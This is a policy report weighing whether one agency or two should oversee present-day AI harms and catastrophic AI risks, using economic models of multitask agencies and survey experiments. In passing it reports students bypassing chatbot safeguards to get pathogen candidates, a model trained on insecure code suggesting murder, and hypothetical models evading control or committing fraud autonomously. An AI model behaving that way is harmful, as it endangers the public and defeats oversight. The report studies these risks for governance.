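# Overseeing present-day AI harms and catastrophic AI risks in one agency

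## The two missions and the bodies that could hold them

Governments that oversee artificial intelligence (AI) have two missions. One is to deal with present-day harms, the damage AI systems already do to identifiable people: discrimination, deception, loss of privacy and unsafe consumer products. The other is to reduce catastrophic risk, the chance that AI contributes to very large and possibly irreversible damage because someone uses it for a weapon or cyberattack or because people lose control of it. Work on catastrophic risk centres on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A government can give both missions to one agency, create an agency for each, or divide the work among existing regulators. The choice affects how much staff, money and ministerial attention each mission gets.

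Present-day harms drew attention first. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported racial bias in software that US courts used to predict whether defendants would reoffend, and by 2019 companies and civic groups had issued 84 statements of principle, mostly about fairness, transparency, privacy and explanation. Catastrophic risk got more attention after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, when the UK, the US and other countries set up safety institutes, government bodies that test and study advanced AI. *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance* (Hadfield 2026) reports that more than 1,000 AI bills had been introduced in US states by mid-2025. Many still dealt with bias, but lawmakers had also become worried about deepfakes, dangerous misuse and loss of control.

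### A case of each, and a case of both

In 2019 researchers examined a system that identified patients at high risk of poor health and found that it gave Black patients lower scores than White patients who were equally at risk. The health-care system had historically spent less on Black patients than on White patients with the same conditions, and the predictions reproduced that gap. This is a typical present-day harm because it has already affected people, and a statistical comparison is enough to show how.

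The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee's *Automated Decision Systems and Frontier Models* (2025), a background paper for a legislative hearing, sets that case beside a very different one, a classroom exercise at MIT. Students tested whether chatbots could help people without specialist training create a pathogen capable of causing a pandemic. Within an hour they had bypassed the safeguards and had four candidate pathogens, along with advice on how somebody might obtain them. Nobody fell ill, and the exercise does not establish how much such advice would help a real novice, since producing a working virus takes much more than a written protocol. A regulator of catastrophic risk has to decide what to do based on this kind of evidence.

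California's 2025 law on frontier models, SB 53 (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025), defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property loss, in a single incident. The definition covers only incidents in which the model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, evades the control of its developer or user, or acts without meaningful human oversight in a way that amounts to a cyberattack or to murder, assault, extortion or theft.

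Theft here includes "theft by false pretense", or fraud, so fraud belongs to both missions. A criminal who clones a woman's voice and calls her parents to ask for money commits an ordinary consumer fraud. A frontier model that made such calls on its own and stole more than $1 billion in one incident would meet California's test for catastrophe. Cases in between are harder to classify. If a gang directs the calls, the clause on unsupervised conduct does not apply, however much they steal. If the model works alone but the losses come from thousands of separate calls, lawyers could dispute whether the calls count as one incident. Cyberattacks can also fall under either mission. The theft of one shop's customer records is a privacy case, while an attack on a power grid could kill people.

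International experts who sort AI risks by cause also group present-day harms with catastrophic risks. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026), which drew on more than 100 contributors, sorts risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. Malicious use includes scams and fraud, according to CADE's *Second International AI Safety Report 2026 warns of expanding capabilities*. In the previous year's edition, it also included biological and chemical attacks.

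### How the work differs

The two missions still ask different things of the people who carry them out.

| | Present-day harms | Catastrophic risk |
|---|---|---|
| Who suffers | Identifiable people, such as a patient, a tenant or a job applicant | Large numbers of people at once, many of whom never used the model |
| How often | Every day, mostly in small or medium amounts | Rarely or never, at very large scale |
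| What counts as evidence | Complaints, case files, comparisons of outcomes between groups | Tests of what a model can do, expert judgement, near misses |
| When the regulator must act | Often after complaints, sometimes before sale | Before release or during development |
| Skills | Consumer and discrimination law, statistics, investigation | Machine learning, adversarial testing, cybersecurity, weapons science |
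| Secrecy | Low: victims need an explanation | High: test results can help an attacker |
| Remedies | Correction, appeal, compensation, fines | Delayed release, stronger safeguards, tighter security, shutdown |

Evidence and timing cause the most trouble. An authority that handles discrimination can wait for a case, prove it and order a remedy, but proof of a catastrophic risk may arrive together with the damage. The International AI Safety Report of 2025 called this the "evidence dilemma": early measures may turn out to be useless, but "waiting for stronger evidence of impending risk could leave society unprepared". In May 2025 the California committee still described frontier risks as speculative and remote for the moment. Nine months later, Bengio and colleagues reported that some risks from the most capable systems had already led to visible harm, while others remained uncertain.

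The timing row describes a tendency, and present-day harms often call for checks before release as well. The committee's paper gives two medical examples. One hospital trained models on the records of 15,000 pneumonia patients, and a very accurate model recommended sending asthmatics home because those in the data rarely died of pneumonia. They had survived because doctors had always given them extra care. Testers caught the error before it hurt anyone. In 2017, hundreds of US hospitals began to use a tool for predicting sepsis that had done well in its maker's own tests. An outside study did not find until 2021 that the tool missed two thirds of cases. Catastrophic risk also calls for oversight after the fact, and SB 53 requires developers to report critical safety incidents within 15 days of discovery, or within 24 hours where death or serious injury is imminent.

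The missions differ more sharply over secrecy. Under SB 53, companies send a state office summaries of the risks from using their models internally. The office must restrict these summaries to staff with a specific need to know, and the public cannot obtain them through a records request. In a discrimination case, secrecy is often part of the injury. For example, a defendant whose bail depends on a proprietary risk score cannot challenge the formula if nobody will show it to the court. An agency with both missions would need some staff to disclose information by default and others to keep it confidential, probably while working on the same companies.

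The two missions need some of the same skills, since both rely on outside auditors and on people who try to make a system fail, but they call for different judgement. Meredith Broussard, a New York University professor whom the committee quotes, counts about 21 mathematical definitions of fairness and says they are mutually exclusive, so somebody must choose one for each type of algorithm. That choice is as much legal and political as technical. Finding out whether a model can help with a pathogen, by contrast, takes a biologist with a security clearance.

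### Why the line is not between now and later

People often call present-day harms "near-term" and catastrophic risks "long-term". In *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI*, Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2019) called it a mistake to see the two as disconnected. They argued that policies and research directions chosen now could shape long-term outcomes, and that people who work on immediate problems could use long-term researchers' forecasting and contingency planning.

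A year later, Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020) made a more exact criticism in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*. They found that writers used the two labels for four different things: how capable the AI is (from today's systems to much more advanced ones), when its effects arrive, how certain those effects are, and how extreme they are. Each of these is a scale, and a problem can be high on one and low on another. An algorithm already in use might entrench an inequality that lasts for generations, which makes it near-term by capability and long-term by impact. The MIT exercise also doesn't fit neatly under either label, because the students used existing chatbots to look into a possible pandemic.

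The confusion has practical effects. Prunkl and Whittlestone give the example of Oren Etzioni, a computer scientist who used a survey of experts to argue that superhuman AI was far off and therefore no threat. Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell replied that the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whom Etzioni was criticizing, had never relied on superhuman AI being close. The real disagreement was over whether work on the problem was important and feasible today. An agency told to look after "long-term risk" could be confused in the same way. Prunkl and Whittlestone were writing about research priorities, not agencies, but two of their scales, certainty and extremity, map well onto the table above. An agency can learn little from the date of a harm. It can learn more from how certain the harm is, which affects what evidence to expect, and how extreme it is, which affects how long the agency can safely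 wait.

Kasirzadeh (2024) goes further and argues in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* that everyday harms can themselves add up to a catastrophe. The paper deals with existential risk, meaning human extinction or a decline from which humanity cannot recover, though a weaker version of the argument covers lesser catastrophes. On the usual "decisive" view, one very powerful AI causes a sudden disaster. On Kasirzadeh's "accumulative" view, many AI systems each do limited damage in different places. The damage spreads through connected systems (markets, media, government), the effects reinforce each other, and society loses some of its ability to correct itself. Eventually, a shock that a healthier society would have absorbed causes an irreversible collapse.

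The paper illustrates this with a scenario set in 2040. Deepfakes have ruined public debate, surveillance has worn away trust, automation has removed nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and household devices are full of security holes. Then an AI-driven cyberattack takes down power grids on three continents. AI trading had already made markets unstable, and they now collapse. Disinformation hinders the emergency response, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

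Kasirzadeh answers two objections. To the objection that past civilisations have collapsed without ending humanity, Kasirzadeh replies that they were far less interconnected than the modern world, where COVID-19 went from one region to a global emergency. To the objection that nobody could track so many small effects, Kasirzadeh replies that the complexity is real and that regulators therefore need to monitor for warning signs. That is a reason to want such monitoring, but it does not show that anyone can build it, and the paper leaves both the danger thresholds and the simulations to future work. The scenario also depends on its trigger, a cyberattack on three continents' power grids, which would concern a frontier-risk office whatever had happened to public trust beforehand. The argument does establish a plausible mechanism by which neglecting present-day harms could make a catastrophe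 worse or more likely. It does not follow that every biased hiring tool is a step towards collapse, and Kasirzadeh says that not all social risks have existential implications.

California's definition of catastrophic risk requires a single incident, so it excludes damage that builds up over years through many systems. If a frontier office's mandate (the tasks and powers the law gives it) used that definition, the office would have no duty to look for such damage.

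### What the different bodies can do

Several kinds of public body could take on some of this work, and the fraud case shows how far each could go.

A consumer-protection authority acts against deceptive or unfair business practices and dangerous products. It could pursue a company that sold voice-cloning software with no safeguards, and can usually seek fines or refunds. A data-protection authority regulates the use of personal information. It could ask where the voice recordings came from, order the company to stop using them and impose a fine. In the EU, these authorities enforce the General Data Protection Regulation, which has applied since 2018 and gives people subject to certain automated decisions a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved". An equality authority investigates discrimination and may support victims in court. The biased health-care system would fall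 clearly within its remit, but it would have little to do with the scam unless the callers targeted, for example, elderly people or one ethnic group.

A safety institute could measure how well the underlying model deceives people and report the results to the developer or the public, but it usually could not order the developer to do anything. The UK's AI Security Institute is part of a government ministry, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, according to ASIS International's account of the 2026 safety report. A full regulator can issue binding rules or orders and punish those who ignore them. If it had authority over frontier models, it could require tests before release or block the release. The main example is the EU AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models.

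Frontier models pose a problem for existing authorities that older AI did not, which Hadfield describes as a loss of legibility. Before 2022, most AI systems did one job inside a bank, an employer or a medical device, and the regulator of that business could see them. A general-purpose model has no fixed use and underlies thousands of products. Its developer keeps the details secret and cannot fully explain its behaviour. For example, researchers who trained a model on insecure computer code found that it also began to suggest murder when giving marital advice. Hadfield compares such models to electricity, which governments regulate directly as well as through rules on the appliances that use it. By this reasoning, a consumer authority could do its work perfectly and still never examine the model causing the problem.

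### Three choices that people run together

Whether to have one agency or two is separate from whether to have one law or two. The EU AI Act regulates both high-risk uses, such as hiring, and general-purpose models, but different authorities enforce different parts of it. A legislature could also pass two laws and have one agency enforce both. Arguments for a single statute, such as shared definitions and a single reporting form, therefore do not show that one agency should enforce it.

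The remaining choice is whether to keep regulation apart from promotion. A duty to help an industry grow can conflict with a duty to restrain it. An agency with only one safety mission could face that conflict too, so splitting the safety missions would not remove it. A single law can provide for both regulation and promotion while assigning them to different bodies. SB 53 sets reporting duties for developers and also starts planning for CalCompute, a public computing resource, but it gives the planning to a separate consortium.

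### One agency, two, or a small addition

Supporters of a single agency want coherent oversight. Kasirzadeh writes of a "risk fragmentation problem", in which separate frameworks for social, catastrophic and existential risk leave blind spots where damage can build up. In *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) observe that a neat division of labour ("you handle fairness, we handle alignment") lets problems at the intersection go unaddressed. Alignment here means making an AI system pursue the goals people intend. Fraud by an autonomous model is one problem at this intersection. A single agency would also spare companies from explaining the same model twice.

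The experts an agency would hire belong to research communities that seldom work together. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, mapped co-authorship across 6,442 conference papers and found that 83% of collaborations stayed within either AI safety or AI ethics. About 5% of papers supplied more than 85% of the links between the fields. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh placed 95.4% of 3,555 papers in a category they call disengagement. Both the 83% and 95.4% figures probably overstate the hostility. A technical paper on a fairness measure has little reason to discuss rogue AI, and in Roytburg and Miller's data, 51% of authors with at least two papers had touched on both subjects. Stix and Maas, in *Bridging the gap*, suggest that the two camps could cooperate through an "incompletely theorized agreement," in which people settle on a policy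 without agreeing on why it is right. For example, both camps could support the same audit requirement, one because it exposes bias and the other because it might expose deception by the model.

Those who prefer two agencies want focus, and each camp has reason to fear that the other's concerns would crowd out its own. Roytburg and Miller summarise a "distraction argument" that talk of unlikely disasters draws money and talent away from people whom AI already hurts. The legal scholar Noam Kolt has the opposite worry. He writes that lawmakers systematically overlook rare, extreme events and that conventional risk analysis encourages them to dismiss whatever is hard to quantify. Kolt found that US and European proposals dealt mainly with immediate harms and left gaps on general-purpose systems, misuse and systemic risk. That finding is dated, since the final EU AI Act included duties for general-purpose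 models, but his point about rare events does not depend on it. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh favour joint work on shared problems but accept that merging the two communities may be undesirable, because forcing them together could dilute independent lines of inquiry.

The remaining position keeps existing regulators in charge of present-day harms and adds a small body for frontier models. A labour inspectorate already understands hiring, and Broussard's remark that one test will not suit every industry supports leaving such work with existing regulators. Hadfield's suggestion of a confidential government register of frontier models would be a modest start, from which larger agencies could grow if the evidence justified them. Kasirzadeh's recommendation also fits this position. Kasirzadeh argues that social and existential risks are connected, but proposes a network of bodies that monitor particular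 sectors and share data, with central oversight of advanced AI development, rather than a single agency. This arrangement depends on the bodies sharing what they know. In the fraud case, the consumer authority would hold thousands of complaints and the frontier body would hold the model's test results, and neither would understand the problem unless somebody had the job of comparing them.

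## How sharing an agency can starve a mission, and what it can save

A single agency could make that comparison easily, but it would also have a single budget, and its director would decide each year how many people work on each mission. If ministers and voters can see the results of only one mission, staff and money may shift towards that mission. This is crowding out, in which one mission loses staff, money or leaders' attention to another in the same agency. Economists first worked out the logic for individual employees.

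### Two tasks, one of them hard to measure

Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, start with a dispute over paying teachers by their pupils' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while opponents expected them to drill pupils on the tested material and neglect curiosity, creative thinking and communication. Both sides could be right, because a reward affects how people divide their effort as well as how hard they work.

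The model has a principal, who sets the reward, and an agent, who does the work. The agent puts effort t₁ into one task and t₂ into another. The principal receives a benefit B that depends on both efforts, and the agent bears a cost C. The principal can observe only x = t₁ + ε, a measure of the first effort with some random error ε, and learns nothing about the second effort. The agent earns a fixed sum plus α₁ for each unit of x. The best reward for the two of them together is then:

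α₁ = (B₁ − B₂·C₁₂/C₂₂) / [1 + r·σ₁²·(C₁₁ − C₁₂²/C₂₂)]

B₁ and B₂ are the benefits of one more unit of effort on the measured and unmeasured tasks, respectively. C₁₁ and C₂₂ are how quickly each task becomes more burdensome as the agent does more of it. C₁₂ is how much harder work on one task makes the other. The tasks are substitutes that compete for the same hours if C₁₂ is positive, and complements that make each other easier if it is negative.

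The ratio C₁₂/C₂₂ is how much unmeasured effort the agent drops for each extra unit of measured effort. The numerator is therefore the gain on the measured task minus the loss on the neglected one. In the denominator, σ₁² is the variance of the measurement error and r is the agent's dislike of risk. A noisy measure makes pay uncertain, and the principal has to compensate the agent for that risk, so the best reward shrinks as either term grows. The final bracket is how much the reward must rise to get one more unit of measured effort.

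As an invented example, let B₁, B₂, C₁₁, C₂₂ and r·σ₁² all equal 1. If the tasks do not affect each other (C₁₂ = 0), the best reward is 0.5. If they are substitutes (C₁₂ = 0.5), it drops to about 0.29, and if they are complements (C₁₂ = −0.5), it rises to about 0.86. If the tasks are still substitutes but the unmeasured one is three times as valuable, the best reward is about −0.29, so the principal would do better to discourage work on the measured task, even though that work is useful.

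Holmstrom and Milgrom also describe a home contractor whose speed is easy to measure but whose care is not. If the job is worthless without care, the owner should pay a flat fee with no bonus for finishing on time. A contractor who doesn't mind doing a certain amount of work will then divide it as the owner asks, but one offered any bonus for speed will put all their effort into speed. Civil servants on fixed salaries are in a fairly similar position, so staff who believe in a mission may well do some of it without reward. They are less likely to keep doing so once promotions and budgets depend on the other mission.

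The same model implies that when an employer divides many small tasks between two workers, one should get the easily measured tasks and the other should get the rest, even if the workers are identical. For AI oversight, that would favour two agencies. But most of the analysis assumes that the agent's burden depends only on total attention, so an hour spent on one task is an hour lost to the other. That assumption excludes an evaluator whose single test of an AI model serves both missions.

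### From an employee to an agency

*Too Many Things to Do* (Biber 2009) applies this reasoning to US federal agencies, treating Congress as the principal. It predicts that an agency will underperform on a goal that is hard to measure and conflicts with one that is easier to measure. An agency can still do well on a hard-to-measure goal if work on it helps with something Congress can see.

This can happen even if the agency is neither lazy nor captured by industry, and even if it wants exactly what Congress wants. Congress cannot be sure of the agency's goals, so it rewards what it can observe, and the agency responds to those rewards. These incentives are cruder than wages. Congress can hold unpleasant hearings, change the agency's budget, or enlarge or shrink its jurisdiction, and the President can block the agency's rules or remove its appointees. All of this takes politicians' time, which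 they hoped to save by delegating.

Political signals can still change an agency's behavior quickly. In 1981, President Reagan appointed a pro-industry general counsel to the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, the US authority on workplace discrimination. The number of lawsuits the agency brought fell almost immediately, even though the appointee's views clashed with its culture, and rose just as abruptly when he left (Carrigan and Poole, *Structuring Regulators*, 2015).

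An agency that deals with present-day harms can report cases closed, fines and refunds. When no catastrophe happens, it could be because an agency prevented one or because its staff did poor work and were lucky. Similarly, according to Carrigan and Poole, the US workplace safety regulator OSHA traditionally spent much more time on rules against accidents than on rules against long-term threats to health, because accidents are easier to identify.

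Agencies cannot always solve this problem by finding better measures, and Biber gives two reasons. Some goals are technically hard to measure. Rare species, for example, are often hard to find, let alone count. Other goals depend so much on values that no objective measure exists. Both AI missions face such difficulties. Nobody can count the pandemics that did not happen, and with 21 competing definitions of fairness, officials can disagree about whether a bias figure has improved.

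A frontier unit could instead report how many models it had tested. But if its budget depended on that number, staff would have a reason to run many easy tests rather than a few difficult ones. Carrigan and Poole call this problem goal displacement, in which an agency works towards simplified targets that do not accomplish its mission.

Some present-day harms are also hard to see. A fraud victim knows the money is gone, but a job applicant rejected by biased software may never find out why. An agency that wants visible results could therefore favour refunds over discrimination cases, even if it had no duty to oversee catastrophic risks.

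Kolt worries about the neglect of rare, extreme events, which adds to the problem. He calls those involving AI "algorithmic black swans" and suggests that they get less attention partly because they arise from interactions among many social and technical systems. He thinks the companies won't address these risks themselves because they bear little of the cost of diffuse damage. Among other measures, he proposes giving worst-case outcomes more weight in cost-benefit analysis.

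As evidence of neglect, Kolt reports that only about 2% of papers at the leading AI conference dealt with safety, and that well-documented harms had received far more resources than larger-scale ones. The conference figure concerns researchers, so it is weak evidence of how officials would divide an agency's budget, and both claims predate the EU AI Act becoming law. He also notes that COVID-19 and the invasion of Ukraine made people more aware of extreme risks. Politicians who neglect a tail risk for years may therefore rush to address it after a disaster, and so would an agency that prioritises whatever earns political credit.

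### An illustration with 100 staff

A small invented example shows both movements. An agency has 100 staff, and its director wants as much visible credit as possible from ministers, the press and the public. The director assigns x people to present-day harms and the other 100 − x to catastrophic risk. Total credit is:

c₁·ln(x) + c₂·ln(100 − x)

Here c₁ and c₂ are the weights that outsiders give to visible work on present-day harms and on catastrophic risk. The logarithm, ln, means that each extra person adds less credit than the one before. The director moves people until one more would earn the same credit on either mission, which happens when c₁/x = c₂/(100 − x). Solving for x gives:

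x = 100·c₁/(c₁ + c₂)

Suppose that in a quiet year c₁ = 1 and c₂ = 0.2, so 83 people work on present-day harms and 17 on catastrophic risk. Then an AI-assisted attack shuts down a power grid, and c₂ jumps to 1.5. Now 60 people work on catastrophic risk and 40 on present-day harms. Either mission can therefore crowd out the other. Work on present-day harms loses more than half its staff even though c₁ has not changed, there are as many victims as before, and a successful fraud case still earns as much credit.

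Extra money doesn't necessarily help the mission it was meant for. Suppose that in the quiet year, legislators who worry about catastrophes pay for 50 more staff but leave the director free to place them. The director keeps the old proportions, so about 42 of them go to present-day harms and 8 to catastrophic risk. To prevent this, the legislators would need ring-fencing, which means reserving staff, money or decision rights for one mission so that they cannot be used for another.

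Real agencies change more slowly. Statutes impose some duties whether or not the agency gets credit for them, directors usually care about more than praise, and a consumer lawyer cannot become a weapons biologist in a month. These constraints protect the less popular mission for a while. They also mean that an agency that let its catastrophe team shrink to 17 people could not quickly build a competent team of 60, however many posts it opened.

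### What a joint agency loses and gains

Having two missions can also lead an agency to do less good work, even if its director divides the staff sensibly. The cause is goal ambiguity, which means that staff are unsure which goal comes first. Carrigan and Poole explain that people work harder towards specific, demanding goals. When there are several goals, staff spend time working out which matters most and find it harder to connect their effort with any result, which lowers their motivation. Managers can no longer count on two employees to treat the same case alike. The former US immigration service, for example, had to remove illegal immigrants while helping needed foreign farm workers enter the country, and the conflict damaged staff morale.

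Carrigan (2018), in *Clarity or collaboration*, used a formal model to show that splitting an agency with more than one mission can be a mistake, even though it is the usual advice. Carrigan (2012), in *Structured to Fail?*, illustrates the same trade-off with a government that wants to prevent a large oil spill and collect a certain sum in oil taxes. The government can give both goals to one agency or divide them between two.

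The politician in charge gains 1 + δ if both goals succeed, α if only spill prevention does, 1 − α if only tax collection does, and nothing if both fail. A joint agency wants to please the politician but does not know α, which is how the model represents goal ambiguity. The agency has a belief about which goal the politician values more, and its confidence in that belief, c, ranges from ½ (a pure guess) to 1 (certainty).

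Outside conditions then make effort on each goal either productive or useless, with even odds. For instance, when the oil price rises, taxes become easier to collect, but spills become harder to prevent because companies drill more. A goal's chance of success equals the share of the budget spent on it if conditions for that goal are good, and zero if they are bad.

Two separate agencies receive fixed budgets from a politician who cannot see the conditions for either goal. Each agency sees only the conditions for its own goal and cannot give unused money to the other. A joint agency sees the conditions for both goals and can spend the money where it will be useful. Combining the agencies makes budgets more flexible but priorities less clear.

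The table gives the politician's expected payoff, worked out from Carrigan's equations for the illustrative values α = 0.7 and δ = 1.

| Conditions for the two goals | Joint agency, unsure of priorities | Joint agency, certain but wrong | Two agencies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always opposite | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.35 |
| Unrelated | 0.44 | 0.41 | 0.35 |
| Always the same | 0.38 | 0.32 | 0.40 |

When conditions for the two goals are opposite or unrelated, the joint agency does better even if it has the politician's priorities backwards, because it never leaves money on a goal that cannot succeed. When conditions always match, moving money between the goals doesn't help, and two agencies with clear instructions do better. A joint agency that is confidently wrong about the priorities does worse than one that is unsure, because the unsure agency splits the budget evenly. *Clarity or collaboration* similarly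 finds that if an agency is misinformed about what politicians value, making it less certain can improve results. The article also finds that coordination matters most when ambiguity does the most damage, so a government may most want to split an agency when splitting it would do the most harm.

For AI, the two missions would probably face the same conditions some of the time. A new model that is unusually good at deception would make fraud harder to stop and loss of control harder to rule out, while a biased hiring tool would affect only the work on present-day harms. The theoretical model assumes that effort on a goal achieves nothing in a bad year, so a loyal agency withdraws from it. That assumption fits catastrophic risk badly. A bad year for a frontier regulator might be one in which a company is about to release an AI model that can help with a pathogen, and more evaluators could then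 be especially valuable. Being able to move staff between missions would still be useful, but they would need to move to the mission that is having a bad year.

The deeper disagreement is about why people are moved. Transfers are the harm in the example with 100 staff, where a credit-seeking director sends people where outsiders will notice them, but they are the main advantage of a joint agency in Carrigan's model, where a loyal agency sends money where it will achieve most. Carrigan assumes loyalty to isolate the effects of ambiguity and coordination. *A Theory of Jurisdictional Assignments in Bureaucracies* (Ting, 2002) allows for agencies that want different policies from the legislature and make choices it cannot observe. In Ting's model, legislators draw jurisdictions and set budgets partly to keep agencies under control. A government deciding about AI would need to judge whether its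 agency is likely to be loyal.

Lee (2016), in *Beyond Agency Core Mission*, offers a way to weigh the burdens within an agency against those between agencies. A narrow mission makes it easier for an agency's leaders to mobilise staff, build expertise and balance goals, but it also means governments spend more on coordination between agencies and on duplicated work. Lee adds that an agency's idea of its core mission tends to stay the same over time, which leaves gaps when new duties arrive. A consumer-protection body that acquired authority over frontier models might treat that work as a sideline for years.

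The invented agency allows a rough estimate of this trade-off. Suppose both missions are equally valuable, so the ideal split is 50 staff each, but political credit leads the joint agency to split them 83 and 17. Two separate agencies would start with 50 people each and lose some of them to duplicated work. By the same logarithmic formula with equal weights, separation is better as long as duplication takes up fewer than about 13 people in each agency. After the power-grid attack, the joint agency's split is 40 and 60, which is close to ideal, so separation is better only if duplication takes up no more than about one person in each. The case for two agencies therefore depends on how badly political credit distorts the joint agency's choices and how much work the missions could share.

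### What the two AI missions could share

Evaluators, the technical staff who test what a model can do and try to get round its safeguards, are probably the most expensive part of an agency to duplicate. Testing whether a model can deceive a pensioner on the telephone takes much of the same software, computing power and skill as testing whether it deceives its developers. A government that pays less than the AI companies will struggle to recruit one good team, let alone two.

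A single agency could arrange access to the models once for both missions. Useful tests may require a version that the public cannot use, perhaps with its safeguards removed, and somebody has to negotiate the terms and keep the connection secure. The agency could also request company documents once, such as descriptions of training data, test results and lists of known faults. A consumer lawyer would check them for misleading claims and a frontier specialist for missing safeguards.

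The biggest benefit of a shared agency might be having incident reports in one place. A sudden rise in complaints about automated calls, for example, could be an early sign that a model was acting without supervision. The two missions could also share legal staff, since both need people who can compel a company to hand over information, protect its trade secrets and defend an order in court.

A similar argument arose after the financial crisis, when the US Congress considered taking bank supervision away from the Federal Reserve. Ben Bernanke, the Fed's chairman, told a hearing in 2010 that supervising banks made the Fed better at monetary policy, and vice versa. Critics replied, according to Carrigan, that the Fed's focus on monetary policy had left too little attention for supervision. Both sides could have been right, since an agency can share information well between its jobs and still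 neglect one of them.

The overlap is smaller than this list suggests. Much present-day harm comes from narrow systems, such as the tool that underestimated how ill Black patients were. Access to a frontier model would not have helped anyone find that fault. Developers that show evaluators embarrassing test results in confidence would probably also be more guarded if the same agency could use those results in a consumer case.

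Classified work is the hardest to share within the agency. Tests of whether a model can help build a weapon may draw on secret information about how such weapons work, so the staff need security clearances, separate rooms and separate computers. A discrimination lawyer at the same agency cannot read the results and may not be allowed to know that the test took place. The agency could circulate a summary without the sensitive details, but a colleague might need those details to see a connection.

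Carrigan and Poole explain that separate offices, computer systems and professional backgrounds can divide an agency as effectively as its organisation chart does. This division reduces goal ambiguity, since each group knows its job, but the agency can lose the exchange of information that was the reason for combining the missions. If the groups are separated enough, they could end up competing for one budget while learning very little from each other.

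### Whether attention is a fixed sum

The distraction argument extends the fear of crowding out from agencies to public debate as a whole. A 2023 *Nature* editorial, which *Big bang, low bar* quotes and disputes, urged people to "[s]top talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". This assumes that the total amount of attention is fixed, so giving more to one danger leaves less for another.

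In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested the claim in three online experiments with 10,800 people. The first, in February 2024, had 3,000 American participants. The second, in May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third, in June, had 4,800 Americans. The researchers recruited participants through the survey platform Prolific, balanced the samples for ideology and gender, and registered their hypotheses in advance.

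One group of participants read five headlines, with short lead texts, about AI as an existential threat. A second group read about AI's immediate dangers, a third read about its benefits, and a control group read nothing. The headlines were real, but ChatGPT had rewritten them in the style of the *New York Times* so that differences in style would not affect the answers. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely the outcomes were within ten years, and how large their impact would be.

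The existential headlines raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause existential risks by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. Ratings of its capability to cause immediate harms also rose, by 0.18 and 0.12, though the second increase was no longer statistically significant after the researchers corrected for the number of tests. If attention were a fixed sum, these ratings should have fallen. In every group of the third experiment, people rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones, and AI as more capable of causing them.

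One result did suggest distraction. In the second experiment, people who had read the existential headlines rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, though after correction the difference just missed the usual threshold for significance (P = 0.051). In the third experiment, which had a larger sample, impact ratings were slightly higher, but the difference could easily have been chance. Ratings of likelihood also varied, rising by 0.36 points in one experiment and hardly at all in the next. Hoes and Gilardi fairly conclude that there is no consistent evidence of distraction.

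Still, the experiments measured the effect of reading five headlines once, so they cannot show what years of coverage would do. The main questions also used separate scales, so people could report more concern about one danger without reporting less about another. In a University of Zurich statement, Hoes cautiously concluded that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of alertness to present problems. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong, went further and treated the study as proof that the distraction claim is false.

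Other survey work suggests that the public worries more about present-day harms than about catastrophic risks. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages about AI and report that concern rises when the subject is jobs, relationships or mental health. They argue that campaigns about extinction have not produced sustained mobilisation. The work comes from organisations interested in effective campaigning, and concern in a message test may not turn into political pressure. If the pattern holds, though, a frontier unit that depended on public support would have less of it between incidents.

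People can worry about fraud and pandemics at the same time, but an agency must divide a limited budget and staff among the risks it oversees. An evaluator who spends an afternoon on a pathogen test cannot also spend it on a hiring tool. Legislators fix the number of posts, a minister's time is limited, and a committee that holds a hearing on one subject has one fewer slot for others. Public concern affects these decisions through politicians, who may respond to whichever danger is in the news rather than to the average level of worry.

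The example with 100 staff shows why the experiments do not settle whether a shared agency would take staff away from present-day harms. There, c₁ stays at 1 throughout, which roughly matches Hoes and Gilardi's finding that alarm about catastrophe leaves concern about present-day harms intact. Work on present-day harms still loses 43 people, because the director divides a fixed staff according to relative credit. Public alarm could also persuade legislators to enlarge the agency, but without ring-fencing it would have to grow from 100 staff to about 208 to keep 83 people on present-day harms after the power-grid attack.

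Governments sometimes give agencies new duties without increasing their budgets. According to research that Carrigan and Poole cite, President George W. Bush did this when the US created the Department of Homeland Security after the attacks of September 2001. He gave the agencies that moved into it new security tasks, which left them less money for their older programmes, whether or not the public had lost interest in those programmes.

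## What happened to earlier regulators with several missions

The models explain how one mission could lead an agency to neglect another, but not how often this happens. To find out, Carrigan used scores that the White House budget office gave to almost every US federal programme between 2002 and 2008. Each score depended partly on whether the programme had met its goals. Carrigan took that part of the score for 1,062 programmes and combined the results, weighted by funding, into a score out of 100 for each of 144 agencies.

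The 38 agencies that combined regulation with other work, such as making grants or running services, averaged 47.9 points, compared with 56.9 for the 106 that did only one or the other. After Carrigan controlled for each agency's funding and political leaning, the gap was 9.5 points, and it was the same size when he compared agencies within the same department. The estimate is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval of about 2 to 17 points.

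The mixed agencies' regulatory programmes scored an average of 49.0, and their other programmes averaged 48.2. These averages count against the common belief that such agencies usually sacrifice regulation for their other duties, since the regulatory programmes should then have scored lower. They do not rule out that individual agencies neglected one duty for another, because the averages would look the same if some agencies neglected regulation and a similar number neglected everything else.

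Goal ambiguity explains only a little of the gap. In the average mixed agency, 29.1% of staff strongly agreed that they knew how their work related to the agency's goals, compared with 32.3% elsewhere. When Carrigan added this measure to his analysis, the gap shrank from 9.5 points to 8.2, but it did not shrink in the comparison within departments.

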